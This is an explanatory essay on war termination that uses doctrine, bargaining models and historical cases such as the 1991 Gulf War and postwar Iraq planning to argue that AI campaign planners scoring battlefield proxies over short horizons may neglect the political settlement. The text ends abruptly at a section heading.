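# War termination and postwar aims in AI-optimized campaign plans

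## What does it mean to plan for the end of a war?

War termination is the process by which fighting stops and the belligerents reach, or fail to reach, terms. If it goes well, it produces the political settlement a state went to war for, meaning an arrangement of power, territory and obligations that holds after the fighting. Armed forces write campaign plans to link a series of military operations over time and space to a strategic purpose, but they can carry out a plan and win every battle without bringing about that settlement. For this reason, Micciche (2026), a US Army strategist, distinguishes warfare, the organization and employment of military power, from war, the use of that power to achieve positive political objectives. Micciche cites the British theorist B.H. Liddell Hart, for whom "the object in war is to attain a better peace".

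Software that helps write military plans gives this old difficulty a new form. An AI planner is any AI system that proposes, scores or selects ways of carrying out a mission, whether it is a trained game-playing agent or a language model. *Military Operations and Artificial Intelligence* (Vestner, 2021) suggests that such systems might assess threats, propose courses of action and even help align an army's ways and means with political aims. The paper also reports an objection that making strategy requires understanding values, costs and the social system in which a war takes place, which may limit what AI can contribute. An AI planner works toward the measures its designers and users give it. If they give it battlefield success, does the plan leave out the political settlement? Stating that question precisely requires some terms from military doctrine and a few from optimization.

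### Levels of war and courses of action

Military writers divide war into three levels. The tactical level covers battles, engagements and strikes. At the strategic level, governments and senior commanders connect the use of armed force to the political purpose of the war. The operational level lies between them. NATO's current planning manual, *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026), describes it as the level at which commanders plan, conduct and sustain campaigns and major operations to accomplish strategic objectives within a theatre. For example, taking a bridge is tactical, while taking the bridge, an airfield and a rail junction in the order that cuts off a province is operational. What the enemy government would concede to get the province back is a strategic question.

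The boundaries are less clear than the scheme suggests. In *Vice Versa*, a critique of US doctrine published by West Point's Modern War Institute, Kendrick (2018) points out that doctrine at the time gave campaigns and major operations almost the same purpose. It described a major operation as a series of tactical actions and a campaign as a series of major operations, both aimed at "strategic and operational objectives". On Kendrick's reading, this brings the idea of a campaign closer to tactics and opens a gap between policy and the military activity meant to serve it. Even many successful operations may not produce a political result.

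A course of action is one possible way of carrying out a mission, and staffs normally draw up several. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Planning* (2017), a US staff analyses the mission, develops courses of action, wargames them, compares them and submits them to the commander for approval before writing the full plan. A staff that compares courses of action by speed, casualties and use of ammunition will recommend a different one from a staff that also considers what kind of government each would leave behind. Kendrick, drawing on work by Janine Davidson, adds that civilian leaders in a crisis want to see a range of approaches and the outcomes each might have, whereas the military procedure is designed to produce a single workable course of action, and its options tend to concern military accomplishment more than policy.

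### End states and termination criteria

An end state is the set of conditions that a plan requires at the end of an operation. There is some dispute over whose conditions these are. For NATO, the end state is a political-strategic statement that defines "an acceptable concluding situation". It will probably come from the North Atlantic Council, the alliance's political body, which should state it well before committing any forces. NATO's manual calls for a situation that is favourable and "self-regulating", meaning that it lasts without continued fighting by the alliance. In a reservation to an older NATO manual on land operations, Germany held that an end state is by definition strategic, that the term should be used only in the singular, and that operational end states do not exist.

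In US doctrine, the Joint Chiefs of Staff distinguish the national strategic end state from a lower-level military end state, the set of conditions that defines achievement of all military objectives. The military end state normally marks the point beyond which the president no longer requires military force as the primary means of achieving the remaining national objectives. Some national objectives may well be unmet at that point, and somebody has to achieve them by other means.

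"The enemy's army has surrendered or dispersed, and our forces hold the capital" is a military end state. A political settlement, by contrast, has to establish who governs the country, on what terms and within which borders, and give the losing side a reason to accept those terms instead of waiting for a chance to overturn them. NATO's manual comes close to this when it states that termination, in most cases, includes "the mutual acceptance of terms and conditions to ensure a lasting settlement". Because an army cannot obtain mutual acceptance by force, the manual calls for political action, with diplomatic and economic instruments alongside the military one, and notes that the process may continue after hostilities end, into stabilization and reconstruction.

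Termination criteria are meant to tie the two together. The Joint Chiefs of Staff define them as standards, approved by the president or the secretary of defense, that a force must meet before its operations can end. The 2017 edition of *Joint Planning* gives a full public definition. A 2020 revision folded the subject into the military end state, and *Joint Doctrine Hierarchy*, a March 2025 chart from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, lists an amended text that readers can open online only with a government access card. In the 2017 edition, planners develop termination criteria before any other element of the design, because the military end state and the objectives depend on them. The criteria must be achievable and measurable. Commanders must also know how the president and the secretary intend to end the operation, and must ensure that the resulting conditions endure. The Joint Chiefs of Staff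 explain that after a hasty or ill-defined ending, the conflict may continue because the adversary renews hostilities or other actors interfere.

So on paper American planners start from the end. Two features of the same doctrine pull the other way. One is the demand for measurable criteria. It is a sensible demand, since a commander has to be able to tell whether the operation is finished, but "no organized resistance for thirty days" is much easier to measure than "the population regards the new government as its own", and a staff under pressure will tend to write down the condition that it can check. The other is the military end state itself. Kendrick thinks that it distorts the whole relationship between policy and operations, because it rests on an unrealistic expectation that responsibility will pass to some other enterprise once the military part is complete. As a device for designing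 a single operation Kendrick accepts it; as a description of how a campaign serves policy, no. (Kendrick also complains that joint doctrine never defines the term. That is hard to square with the 2017 edition, which does offer a definition, though one general enough to explain the complaint.)

The older US scheme of phases encouraged the same expectation. Until 2017, joint doctrine divided an operation into six phases, numbered 0 to V: shape, deter, seize the initiative, dominate, stabilize, and enable civil authority. Individual plans used their own numbering. In the 2003 plan for Iraq, for instance, Phase III was major combat and Phase IV was post-combat operations. The 2017 edition dropped the six-phase model but kept phasing as a planning tool. A year later, according to Kendrick, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, General Joseph Dunford, was still publicly expressing frustration with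 the old model. Phases are a reasonable way to organize a large undertaking, but they also let a staff plan the combat phase in detail while the next phase remains little more than a heading. By then, decisions about combat, such as which bridges to destroy and which officials to arrest, will already have determined much of what the later phase can achieve.

### What it is to optimize

Optimizing means searching possible plans for the one with the highest score. The score comes from an objective, which may be a formula, a reward that a system receives in training, or an instruction in ordinary language. Military doctrine also uses "objective" to mean a goal, and NATO's examples are "seizing a terrain feature" and neutralizing an enemy force or capability. Both senses apply when a staff uses a military goal to score plans. What people care about is often hard to measure, so they replace it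 with a proxy, a measurable quantity such as the number of targets destroyed.

A planner also needs a horizon, a limit on how far into the future it counts consequences. With a horizon of 60 days, an event on day 61 has no effect on the score, however good or terrible it is. Other ways of treating the future are less abrupt. For example, a planner can use a discount factor, a number below 1 by which it multiplies a result's value for each step of delay. It can also add a terminal value at the horizon, which estimates how good the resulting situation is for what comes later.

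The next step is to search for plans that score well on the objective. A human staff compares three or four courses of action, while a computer can compare many more. A wider search finds plans with higher scores, but it does not account for anything the objective leaves out. If the objective counts only captured ground, a plan that wrecks a country's courts scores the same as one that preserves them, as long as both capture the same ground.

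### Three ways to neglect the settlement

A hypothetical case shows how an army can capture a city without securing a political settlement. The army has to take a river port, and its staff has two courses of action. In the assault, troops fight through the centre and hold the city after 10 days, losing 200 soldiers. Their shelling wrecks the power station, the mayor and most of the police flee, and after a year the city still has had no government that its residents accept. In the encirclement, troops close the roads and bargain with the garrison, which surrenders on day 40, after the army has lost 100 soldiers. The city council stays in place and, from the start of the third month, runs the city with the residents' consent.

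Suppose the objective gives 100 points for taking the city and subtracts 1 point for each day of fighting and 1 point for every 10 soldiers lost. The assault scores 100 − 10 − 20 = 70, and the encirclement scores 100 − 40 − 10 = 50. A planner with this objective would pick the assault even with a ten-year horizon, because the objective leaves out the settlement and nothing that happens in the later years changes the score. Micciche's account of Vietnam describes a similar problem on the scale of a whole war. Pentagon officials translated a policy of attrition into essentially tactical tasks, such as killing more enemy troops or bombing certain targets. US forces carried out these tasks with impunity and generated a mass of data about them, but their strategy never set out defined and feasible outcomes.

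Now suppose that the staff notices the omission and adds 5 points for every month in which a government acceptable to the residents runs the city, but keeps a horizon of 60 days. Neither course of action earns any of the new points in that time, so the assault still leads by 70 to 50 and the planner still picks it. With a longer horizon, the two are tied at the end of the sixth month, and the encirclement leads by 100 to 70 after a year. The result changes only because the counting stops later, since the facts about the city and the values in the objective are the same. Real plans risk leaving the settlement out of the score in this way whenever their horizon is the end of combat, because the acceptance of terms and the reconstruction that NATO counts as part of termination may come months or years afterwards.

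The remaining form of neglect is harder to spot because the paperwork looks complete. The plan covers a full year and counts good government at 5 points a month, but it assigns that part to a civilian ministry. The military planner is responsible only for the capture, the time and the losses. It compares 70 with 50, picks the assault and hands over the city. The ministry receives a place with no electricity, no council and few police, where the best it can score in the example is zero. The two offices end the year with 70 points when they could have had 100. The ministry was responsible for the settlement, but the military planner made the choice that decided it and had no reason to count it. Micciche reports that General Tommy Franks, who oversaw the invasion of Iraq, proposed much the same split to policymakers, in which they would look after "the day after" and he would take care of "the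 day of".

Dividing the work between military and civilian planners can be reasonable. NATO separates military from non-military strategic objectives and leaves the latter to diplomatic, economic and information instruments, and few people would want generals to decide alone who governs a conquered city. The division becomes a problem when one office's choices determine what another can achieve and nobody compares the courses of action on their combined result. Giving the military planner a longer horizon would not solve this, nor would adding staff to a ministry that arrives only after the military plan ends.

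The figures in the example were invented to favour the encirclement. A siege can starve a city and embitter it for a generation, in which case a quick assault might be better on every count, including the settlement. A planner that doesn't account for the settlement may therefore reach a good one by luck. But it can't tell whether it has, and it will recommend the fastest way to take a city with the same confidence even when that makes the city ungovernable.

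## How do wars end, and why does winning battles not settle them?

In the river port example, the garrison simply lost, quickly or slowly, but a real enemy decides when to stop fighting. Its government, army and people may decide differently, so a planner that aims at a political settlement has to estimate what would bring each of them to accept terms.

Scholars have written far less about how wars end than about how they begin. Foster and Brewer (1976), in *And the Clocks Were Striking Thirteen*, complained that military analysts concentrated on starting and conducting wars and largely ignored how to end them on acceptable terms. Moten (2010), in *War Termination*, the proceedings of a conference at West Point, still found the topic "curiously neglected". The existing theory is nevertheless enough to show what a planner would have to know, and much of it starts from Clausewitz.

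### Clausewitz and Iklé on the purpose of fighting

Carl von Clausewitz, a Prussian general who fought against Napoleon, defined war in *On War* both as "an act of force to compel our enemy to do our will" and as an act of policy that continues political dealings by additional means. In *How Wars End* (2010), the foreign-policy writer Gideon Rose treats these definitions as two halves of one activity. The coercive half is beating the enemy, and the constructive half is working out what one wants and how to get it. Leaders therefore have to judge every act in war by both military and political criteria. This is awkward, so governments are tempted to separate the military work from the political work, as General Franks proposed before the invasion of Iraq. Rose objects that leaders can ignore political questions only while the armies are still contesting the outcome. The questions return in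 what he calls the endgame, when the general result is becoming clear and the two sides are in effect discussing the details of the settlement, often while still shooting.

Clausewitz defined war as an act of force to compel an enemy to do our will, which requires changing the enemy's decisions. Destroying their tanks may help, but they can still refuse to give in. Clausewitz also warned that the result of a war is never final, because the losing state may treat defeat as a temporary misfortune that later politics can put right.

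Fred Iklé, a Swiss-born American strategist who later served as an under secretary of defense, applied this to military staffs in *Every War Must End* (1971). He argued that officers can plan intricate operations with great skill and still fail to see that the outcome of the war, not of its campaigns, determines whether their plans serve the country. Fighting takes so much effort that it leaves little attention for what lies beyond it. Michael Krepon, writing about the book for the blog Arms Control Wonk (2013), takes Iklé to conclude that leaders who decide on war owe their country a military and a diplomatic strategy for ending it on favourable terms. In a preface to a later edition, Iklé added that the United States should not go to war on a strategy of punishing the enemy by bombing targets whose destruction does nothing to defeat its forces. This warning is useful to anyone who scores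 a plan by targets destroyed, but it still puts heavy emphasis on military defeat, and a government can lose most of its forces without agreeing to anything.

Iklé's opening case was Japan in 1941. Japanese leaders debated the best date for striking Pearl Harbor and thought through the immediate effects, but they barely considered how the war would end (Tierney, 2014, *Mastering the Endgame of War*). They knew the United States had far greater resources, but hoped that early victories and a long war of attrition would wear down the American public until Washington offered a favourable peace. Prime Minister Tojo Hideki compared the decision to jumping, eyes closed, off the veranda of Kyoto's Kiyomizu Temple, which stands over a cliff.

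These men had reasons to fight. HistoryNet describes their alternatives in mid-1941 as economic ruin under American trade pressure, submission to a demand that Japan leave China, or war, and cites the political scientist Scott Sagan, who calls the theme of Japanese irrationality "highly misleading". But they had no good reason to expect the Americans to stop fighting. The last step of the plan was a decision that only Washington could make, and the first step, a surprise attack that killed more than 2,000 Americans, made that decision much less likely.

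### The range of deals that beat fighting

Fearon, in *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995), asks why wars keep happening even though they use up lives and money. In political scientists' simple model, these losses leave the two governments together with less than they had before the war. Some division of whatever they are fighting over should therefore leave both better off than the war would.

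Suppose two states, A and B, dispute a province worth 100 points. A would win a war with probability 0.7, and the winner would take the whole province. Whoever won, A would lose 10 points from the fighting and B would lose 15. A can therefore expect 0.7 × 100 − 10 = 60 from war, and B can expect 0.3 × 100 − 15 = 15. A should accept any deal that gives it more than 60, and B should accept any deal that leaves it more than 15, so any split that gives A between 60 and 85 is better than war for both. For example, a split of 70 to 30 gives A 10 points more than it could expect from fighting and B 15 more.

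In general, if the prize is worth V, A's chance of winning is p, and the costs of war are c(A) and c(B), both sides prefer a deal when A's share x satisfies

pV − c(A) < x < pV + c(B).

Political scientists call this interval the bargaining range. Its width equals the two sides' combined costs of fighting, 25 points in the example, so higher costs leave more room for a deal.

If such a range always exists, a theory of war has to explain why governments fail to agree on a deal within it. Fearon's first explanation is that each side has private information and a motive to lie about it. His second is that neither side may be able to promise credibly to keep a deal. Fearon also considered indivisible prizes, such as a holy city. Powell (2006) replies that a bargaining range exists even then, and that the obstacle is again the inability to make a credible promise.

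### What battles reveal

Each government knows things about its own army that the other does not, and a weak state gets a better deal if it convinces its opponent that it is strong. B therefore cannot take A's word for its strength. Suppose that A is either strong, with a 0.9 chance of winning the war, or weak, with a 0.5 chance. A knows which it is, while B puts the chance that A is strong at one in four. B therefore estimates A's chance of winning at 0.6. It expects 25 points from fighting, so it will concede at most 75 of the 100 at stake. If A is strong, it expects 80 from fighting and rejects the offer. Together, the two sides expect 105 points from a prize of 100. *Rationalist Theories of War* (Slantchev 2014) discusses such clashing expectations as mutual optimism.

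Now they fight a battle that a strong army would win three times in four and a weak army once in four. B revises its belief using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.

| Result so far | B's belief that A is strong | B's estimate of A's chance of winning the war | Most that B will concede | Is there a deal that a strong A accepts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No battle yet | 0.25 | 0.60 | 75 | No |
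| A wins one | 0.50 | 0.70 | 85 | Yes, from 80 to 85 |
| A wins two | 0.75 | 0.80 | 95 | Yes, from 80 to 95 |
| A loses one | 0.10 | 0.54 | 69 | No |

One victory creates a range of settlements both sides would accept where none existed before, while a defeat leaves them further from agreement, even though A's real strength is the same. The numbers exclude the soldiers killed and the ground that changes hands in a battle, and they keep the remaining costs of war at 10 and 15. R. Harrison Wagner's *Bargaining and War* (2000) and Branislav Slantchev's *The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations* (2003) develop this idea in models where governments fight and bargain at the same time. In Slantchev's model, governments learn from battle results, which nobody can fake, and from offers, which both sides manipulate. Fighting stops being useful once they learn nothing new from it.

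Winning battles therefore helps to end a war, but only up to a point. In the example, B is about 99 percent sure that A is strong after A wins five battles in a row, and B learns almost nothing from a sixth. If the two sides still haven't settled by then, something other than B's uncertainty about A's strength is preventing a settlement, and A could keep winning for years without removing it.

The winner may also demand more. After one victory B would concede up to 85, but A's leaders, encouraged by it, may now want the whole province or a different government in B's capital. Moten's foreword quotes the American diplomat George Kennan, who said that "war has a momentum of its own" and leads governments away from their original purposes. If A's demands rise as fast as B's offers, winning battles brings the two sides no closer to an agreement.

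Many victories in battle have failed to end the war. In a 2015 lecture, *How Do Wars End*, the historian Hew Strachan points out that the War of the Spanish Succession continued for nine years after the Duke of Marlborough's victory at Blenheim in 1704. Frederick the Great's defeat of the Austrians at Leuthen in 1757 saved Prussia, but the Seven Years War lasted until 1763. Strachan (2026) expands the argument in *How do wars end*, describing battles since the eighteenth century as waypoints on a road through exhaustion and only rarely as end points. *Battles, Campaigns, and Wars*, an older historical essay, warns against inferring how wars end from how battles end, and drily defines a campaign as a collection of battles "grouped together for bookkeeping purposes".

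### When neither side trusts the other to keep the deal

Suppose instead that A and B agree on everything, including A's 0.7 chance of winning, and have drafted a split of 70 to 30. The terms require B to hand in its heavy weapons, after which A would win a new war with probability 0.95. A year later, A could demand the rest of the province. Fighting then would be worth 0.05 × 100 − 15 = −10 to B, so B would give in and end up with nothing. Fighting on today is worth 15 to B, so it rejects the deal, even though the 30 it is offered is twice that. Raising the offer to 40 or 50 would not change B's answer, because A could later take that back too. Even if A's leaders sincerely intend to keep their word, no court can hold them to it, and their successors may think otherwise.

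Powell traces the commitment problem to large, rapid shifts in power, including shifts that a deal itself would cause. His examples are Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis of 1938 and the Golan Heights in the 1967 war. Czechoslovakia's main fortifications stood in the borderland that Germany demanded, so giving up that land also meant giving up much of its ability to defend the rest.

A government that has too little trust in its enemy may reasonably want to destroy the enemy's power to break an agreement instead of signing one. Dan Reiter's *How Wars End* (2009), a different book from Rose's, uses this to explain why states sometimes refuse to lower their demands after severe military setbacks. Britain fought on after the fall of France in 1940 partly because its leaders doubted that Hitler would keep any peace. Fearon's *Fighting Rather than Bargaining* gives a similar reason for the Allies'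 demand for unconditional surrender from January 1943. Strachan puts more weight on alliance politics, arguing that Roosevelt and Churchill adopted the policy to placate Stalin, who was pressing them to open a second front that year. Both motives could have contributed.

Fearon also sees a difficulty with using the commitment problem to explain long wars, because they often end in negotiated settlements. If distrust ruled out every deal for five years, something has to explain why a deal became possible in the sixth. Outside guarantors, monitors or staged disarmament might explain it in a particular case, but the commitment problem alone can't.

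A campaign plan can make the problem better or worse. Destroying one of B's battalions improves A's chances in the next battle, but it also leaves B more exposed if B signs a settlement and A then breaks the terms. A planner that scores only destroyed battalions accounts for A's improved chances but not for B's exposure, which could be what keeps B fighting.

### Leaders who fight on to save themselves

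So far we have treated A and B as single actors. Hein Goemans, in *War and Punishment* (2000), considers what defeat would do to each side's leader. An elected leader who loses a war will probably lose office but remain free and alive. A highly repressive dictator can often survive a modest defeat. In Goemans's account, the leaders most likely to prolong a losing war are those in between, who rule by partial repression and exclude part of the population from power. Even a modest defeat may cost them their office and then their freedom or their lives, so they have little more to lose by fighting on and risking a disastrous one.

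Such a leader has little reason to cut losses. Suppose B's chance of winning has fallen to 0.1 and A offers to leave it 30 points. The country should accept, because fighting on is worth only 0.1 × 100 − 15 = −5. But if the leader expects prison after any result short of victory, accepting means certain prison, while fighting on gives a one in ten chance of avoiding it. Goemans uses this logic to explain why Germany's rulers in the First World War expanded their aims as their prospects worsened. They feared revolution unless they won gains large enough to satisfy the population after so much sacrifice.

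This implies that the side that is ahead may gain more by offering terms to a few individuals than by capturing another town. Strachan argues that a victor has to offer terms that make surrender palatable. These may only spare the lives of those who give up, or they may be generous, like Bismarck's terms for Austria after Prussia defeated it in 1866. A planner with no variable for the enemy leader's fate cannot compare an offer of exile with an air strike.

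### Who is left to make peace?

Wars end in negotiated terms more often than the idea of decisive victory suggests. In *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* (1997), the political scientist Barbara Walter found that negotiation resolved 55 percent of wars between states from 1940 to 1990, but only 20 percent of civil wars. The remaining interstate wars include total defeats and wars that stopped without a settlement. Strachan holds that all wars end with negotiation, even those that end in unconditional surrender. The disagreement is mostly about definitions. Walter separates settlements from victories, whereas Strachan argues that even after a victory, someone on the losing side has to accept that the war is over and make others stop fighting.

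Losing battles does not always make a side accept defeat. The Soviet Union lost 3 million men between June and December 1941 and fought on. The decision to accept defeat normally falls to a government, but its army and people may not follow it. In 1918 Germany's government sought terms while its armed forces disputed that they had lost. At Sedan in 1870 the Prussians beat the French army and captured Emperor Napoleon III. Napoleon accepted the result but was deposed within days, and a new French government raised fresh forces and fought for nearly five more months. Prussia's battlefield victory was about as complete as a staff could plan for, but it led to the fall of the ruler who was willing to concede.

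A successful strike on a leadership can have the same effect, even though it looks excellent in planning terms because it disrupts the enemy's command and loses few soldiers. A peace requires people who can agree to terms and whom soldiers, police and rival politicians will obey when they order a halt. If the strike kills them, their successors may lack that authority, or may need to prove their toughness before they can risk a concession. Commanders in the field may also go on fighting on their own. The killing of Iran's leader in the 2026 war raised this problem acutely. In other cases the leader is the main obstacle to peace and a successor would settle, so the effect of a strike depends on who comes next and what they control, which a count of destroyed command posts does not measure.

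In August 1945 the Allies benefited from leaving in place an authority that could order a surrender. According to Strachan, they reassured the Japanese government that the emperor would remain. When he announced the surrender, large Japanese armies in China and elsewhere laid down their arms, even though they had not lost on their own fronts. In Germany the Allies dealt with Karl Dönitz, Hitler's appointed successor, who had little legitimacy but enough for a surrender.

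The longer-term record of removing governments by force is poor. For the book *Catastrophic Success* (2021), political scientist Alexander Downes compiled all instances of foreign-imposed regime change over the past two centuries. The Institute for Security and Conflict Studies' summary of the book reports that regime change makes civil war in the target country and the violent removal of its leaders more likely, and does not make later conflict between the intervening state and the target less likely. In an earlier essay, *Regime Change Doesn't Work*, Downes wrote that more than 40 percent of affected states had a civil war within ten years. The book puts the figure at about one-third.

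Either rate is high, but neither proves by itself that the interventions caused the wars, since foreign powers often overthrow governments in countries that are already in turmoil. The increased likelihood is therefore stronger evidence than the raw percentage. Overthrowing a government can lead to civil war in several ways. Downes notes that civil war can be part of removing a regime and suppressing what is left of it, as in Hungary in 1919, where a Romanian invasion unseated a Communist government and its successor killed roughly 5,000 supposed Communists and their supporters. A defeated army may also scatter with its weapons instead of disbanding, and an imposed leader has to please a foreign sponsor and a domestic public that want different things.

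The type of regime change also matters. In the chapter *Foreign-Imposed Regime Change and the Survival of Leaders*, Downes argues that when interveners replace only the leader and pay little attention to supporting institutions, the new leader is more likely to lose power through force or the threat of it. Replacing only the leader is attractive to military planners because it is quick and needs few troops.

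### American endgames and the tent at Safwan

Leaving the enemy's government in place does not produce a settlement either, unless someone has decided what to ask of it. Rose's history of American wars since 1917 is largely about leaders who had not decided this by the time the fighting was ending. In Korea, negotiators settled the armistice line and other military questions within six months, but the war continued for almost another year and a half over whether to send home Communist prisoners who did not want to go. Rose counts more than 124,000 casualties on the UN side, including 9,000 American dead, while that was the only contested issue. The agreement that ended the American war in Vietnam let the United States withdraw and recover its prisoners, but its terms did not hold, and South Vietnam fell two years later.

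The Gulf War of 1991 is the clearest case, because the military campaign went so well. A US-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait within weeks. On 3 March its commander, General Norman Schwarzkopf, met Iraqi generals at Safwan, an airfield in southern Iraq, to settle the ceasefire terms, including prisoners, minefields and a line to keep the armies apart. The Iraqis asked to fly helicopters because so many roads and bridges had been destroyed, and Schwarzkopf agreed to allow even armed ones. Iraqi forces then used helicopters against the Shiite and Kurdish uprisings that followed the defeat.

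Schwarzkopf had little political guidance for the meeting, and the agenda covered matters that soldiers would be expected to settle. Beyond freeing Kuwait, President George H.W. Bush's administration had the political aim of dealing with the continuing threat from Iraq. According to Rose, officials had convinced themselves that one of Saddam Hussein's subordinates would remove him after such a humiliating defeat. Instead, Saddam kept control of the security apparatus and crushed the revolts with what remained of the army. Washington ended up containing Iraq for years, which it had hoped to avoid. The war still achieved its main aim of freeing Kuwait. But the coalition probably had the most bargaining power on the day of the talks, and it had no list of political terms to demand.

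Exercises can train staffs in this habit. Tierney describes American war games from 2002 against a fictional country that combined features of Iran and Iraq. Huba Wass de Czege, a retired brigadier general who took part, objected that the games stopped once US control of key places looked like a matter of time, when victory "seems inevitable to us (not necessarily to the enemy)". In the bargaining model, the enemy's estimate has to change. A system that learned from such games would have no examples of the period in which a losing government decides whether to settle, go underground or wait for the coalition to tire.

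### The objection from 1945

Decisive victory does sometimes settle a war. Rome ended its wars with Carthage in 146 BC by destroying the city and killing or enslaving its people. The Allies completely defeated Germany and Japan in 1945, and both countries later became stable democracies and allies of the states that had defeated them. If total victory can settle a war, perhaps a planner should pursue it and leave postwar aims for later.

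The bargaining model partly supports this objection. When no promise from the enemy is credible, destroying its power to fight removes the commitment problem, which may justify very great sacrifice. A limited peace with Hitler would almost certainly have been worse. In its notice of Downes's book, the Oslo peace research institute PRIO counts the regime changes in Germany, Japan and Italy as successes, though they took great sacrifice. It contrasts them with Afghanistan, Iraq and Libya, where eliminating the regimes was easy but replacing them was hard.

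Yet Rose argues that defeating the Axis in 1945 was necessary but not sufficient for the international order that American leaders wanted. They needed Stalin's help to destroy Hitler, and this left the Soviet Union in control of half of Europe. The struggle over the political order continued until the creation of NATO and the postwar arrangements of the late 1940s and early 1950s. Rose also stresses that the United States was stronger relative to other countries than any state in modern history had been, an advantage few victors can count on.

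A plan for total victory also has to cover governing the defeated country. Once the enemy's government is gone, the victor no longer needs its consent, but has to police the streets, feed the cities, pay officials and decide who may hold power. In the example of the province, if A loses 5 points a year holding it against an unwilling population, a prize of 100 points is used up in twenty years. The Allies accepted the task of governing and prepared for it early. The US Army opened its School of Military Government at the University of Virginia in 1942, more than two years before American troops held any German territory.

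## Why was planning for postwar Iraq neglected in 2003?

The U.S. Defense Department formed its office for postwar administration in January 2003, about eight weeks before the war started in March and more than a year after the generals had begun planning the invasion. Major combat lasted about three weeks. The Iraqi army and police then dispersed, looters wrecked the ministries the Americans had planned to run the country through, and an insurgency took hold.

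Many people did plan for the aftermath of the war. *After Saddam* (2008), a study by the research organization RAND for the US Army, found that many agencies identified likely postwar problems in 2002 and early 2003 and suggested ways of handling them. Few if any of their ideas made it into the serious planning for the war. Rathmell (2005), in *Planning post-conflict reconstruction in Iraq*, also rejects the common claim that there were no postwar plans and asks instead how good they were. (Rathmell co-wrote the RAND study, so the two are not independent.) The question is why the government went to war without acting on so many warnings.

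### From the first order to the looting

On 27 November 2001 Secretary of Defense Donald Rumsfeld ordered Central Command (CENTCOM), the headquarters for US operations in the Middle East, to plan the removal of Saddam Hussein by force. Its commander, General Tommy Franks, developed a 1998 plan into OPLAN 1003V. On 28 December he briefed President George W. Bush on the concept, which had four phases: winning international support and preparing to deploy, shaping the battlefield, major combat, and post-combat operations. The prepared briefing did not cover the phases, and Franks showed the slides on them only because Secretary of State Colin Powell asked a question. The slide on Phase IV, post-combat operations, gave its length as "unknown", though Franks expected it to take years. The phase was to end when Iraq had a representative government, could defend its borders and keep internal order,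 and had no weapons of mass destruction.

RAND takes much of its account of these meetings from the memoirs Franks published in 2004. By then the occupation was in trouble, and Franks had good reason to stress how early the aftermath had come up.

For most of 2002, few people could see the plan. CENTCOM's land command would lead the ground invasion and the first stage of Phase IV, but until October only one of its officers below the rank of brigadier general had access to the plan. In August, Franks told Bush and the National Security Council that Phase III would take 90 days. Phase IV still had no definite length. Franks also raised the possibility of "catastrophic success", in which Iraqi resistance collapsed so early that lawlessness followed.

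Civilian officials worked on the aftermath separately. The State Department's Future of Iraq project brought Iraqis together in 17 working groups, which wrote more than 2,000 pages on subjects from courts to water supply. The papers set no priorities and assigned no tasks, so they were not a plan, though planners could have built one from them. From August, a steering group of White House, State Department, Pentagon and CIA officials met three times a week, mainly to discuss what the invasion needed, such as bases and overflight rights. A working group under it produced detailed plans for humanitarian relief but vague ones for reconstruction.

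In December 2002 CENTCOM rehearsed the invasion in a wargame, Internal Look. The players concentrated on Phases I to III. Gary Luck, a retired general advising them, asked what the military would do in Phase IV, and nobody had a ready answer.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff responded by creating Task Force IV, a staff of 58 meant to become the core of a postwar headquarters. It assembled in Florida in January 2003, while technicians were still wiring its offices, and left for Kuwait about two weeks later. A one-star general led it and had to deal with commanders who had three or four stars. Its political adviser was an expert on China. The task force did not see the war plans until late February. On 21 February it sent ten questions up the chain of command, including which legal system and currency Iraq would have and what to do with the prisons. It received no answers. The land command dissolved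 the task force in the last week of March, and no office took charge of its documents.

On 20 January, a presidential directive, NSPD-24, gave the Defense Department primary responsibility for postwar Iraq. Jay Garner, a retired lieutenant general, led the new Office of Reconstruction and Humanitarian Assistance (ORHA). On 21 and 22 February, Garner gathered several hundred officials to review the plans. They discussed 23 Iraqi ministries, and ORHA had to name interim American advisers for 17 of them. When someone asked who would keep order after Saddam fell, CENTCOM's representatives replied that the military would defeat his forces and remove him from power but would not provide security afterwards, and nobody else took on the job.

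ORHA went to Kuwait in mid-March with 151 people, about half of what Garner considered the minimum. The land commander did not want a mostly civilian organization inside his headquarters, so ORHA worked from a Hilton hotel 45 minutes away, at first without desks, telephones or computers.

US forces took Baghdad on 9 April. By the time Garner arrived on 21 April, looters had destroyed the headquarters of 17 of the 23 ministries, often tearing out the wiring and plumbing before setting fire to the buildings. American soldiers had mostly stood aside. They had no orders to establish law and order and may have been too few to do so. ORHA's advisers, who had expected to take over working ministries, walked the streets asking whether anyone knew people who had worked in a ministry. On 24 April Rumsfeld told Garner that the president would appoint a permanent envoy, L. Paul Bremer.

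### What officials expected to find

Senior officials expected the fighting to have a clear end and leave Iraq stable. They thought Iraqis would welcome the troops, civil servants would keep the ministries running, and the Iraqi police and regular army would keep order, so the United States could leave quickly. Administration officials hoped to have only two divisions, or 30,000 to 40,000 troops, in Iraq by the autumn of 2003. CENTCOM briefing slides from 2002, which the National Security Archive later obtained and released, projected a force of only about 5,000 by December 2006. But the United States had 150,000 troops in Iraq on the eve of the January 2005 elections (Hendrickson and Tucker, *Revisions in Need of Revising*, 2005).

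Other estimates before the war were much higher:

| Who made the estimate | Troops | For what |
|---|---|---|
| Administration officials | 30,000–40,000 | US presence by autumn 2003 |
| General Franks | up to 250,000 | End of Phase III |
| Task Force IV | at least 200,000 | US share of a postwar headquarters' force |
| Task Force IV, when the Army's chief of staff asked | 300,000–500,000 | Postwar operations, depending on conditions at the start |

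The Army chief of staff, General Eric Shinseki, told the Senate in February 2003 that stabilizing Iraq after the war would take several hundred thousand soldiers. Two days later Deputy Secretary of Defense Paul Wolfowitz told a House committee that it was "hard to conceive" of needing more forces to stabilize Iraq than to conquer it.

The number of troops needed to defeat an army depends largely on that army, while the number needed to keep order afterward depends more on the country's population. In Kosovo in 1999, the peacekeeping force had about 20 soldiers for every 1,000 inhabitants. At that ratio, Iraq, with about 25 million people, would have needed 500,000 soldiers. RAND estimates that US units in Baghdad could muster no more than 15,000 soldiers for active security work among 6.2 million people, or 2.4 per 1,000. The Kosovo ratio is a crude guide, since needs also vary with terrain,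 the level of violence and the quality of the local police, but even half of it would have required 250,000 soldiers in Iraq.

### How the invasion plan made the aftermath worse

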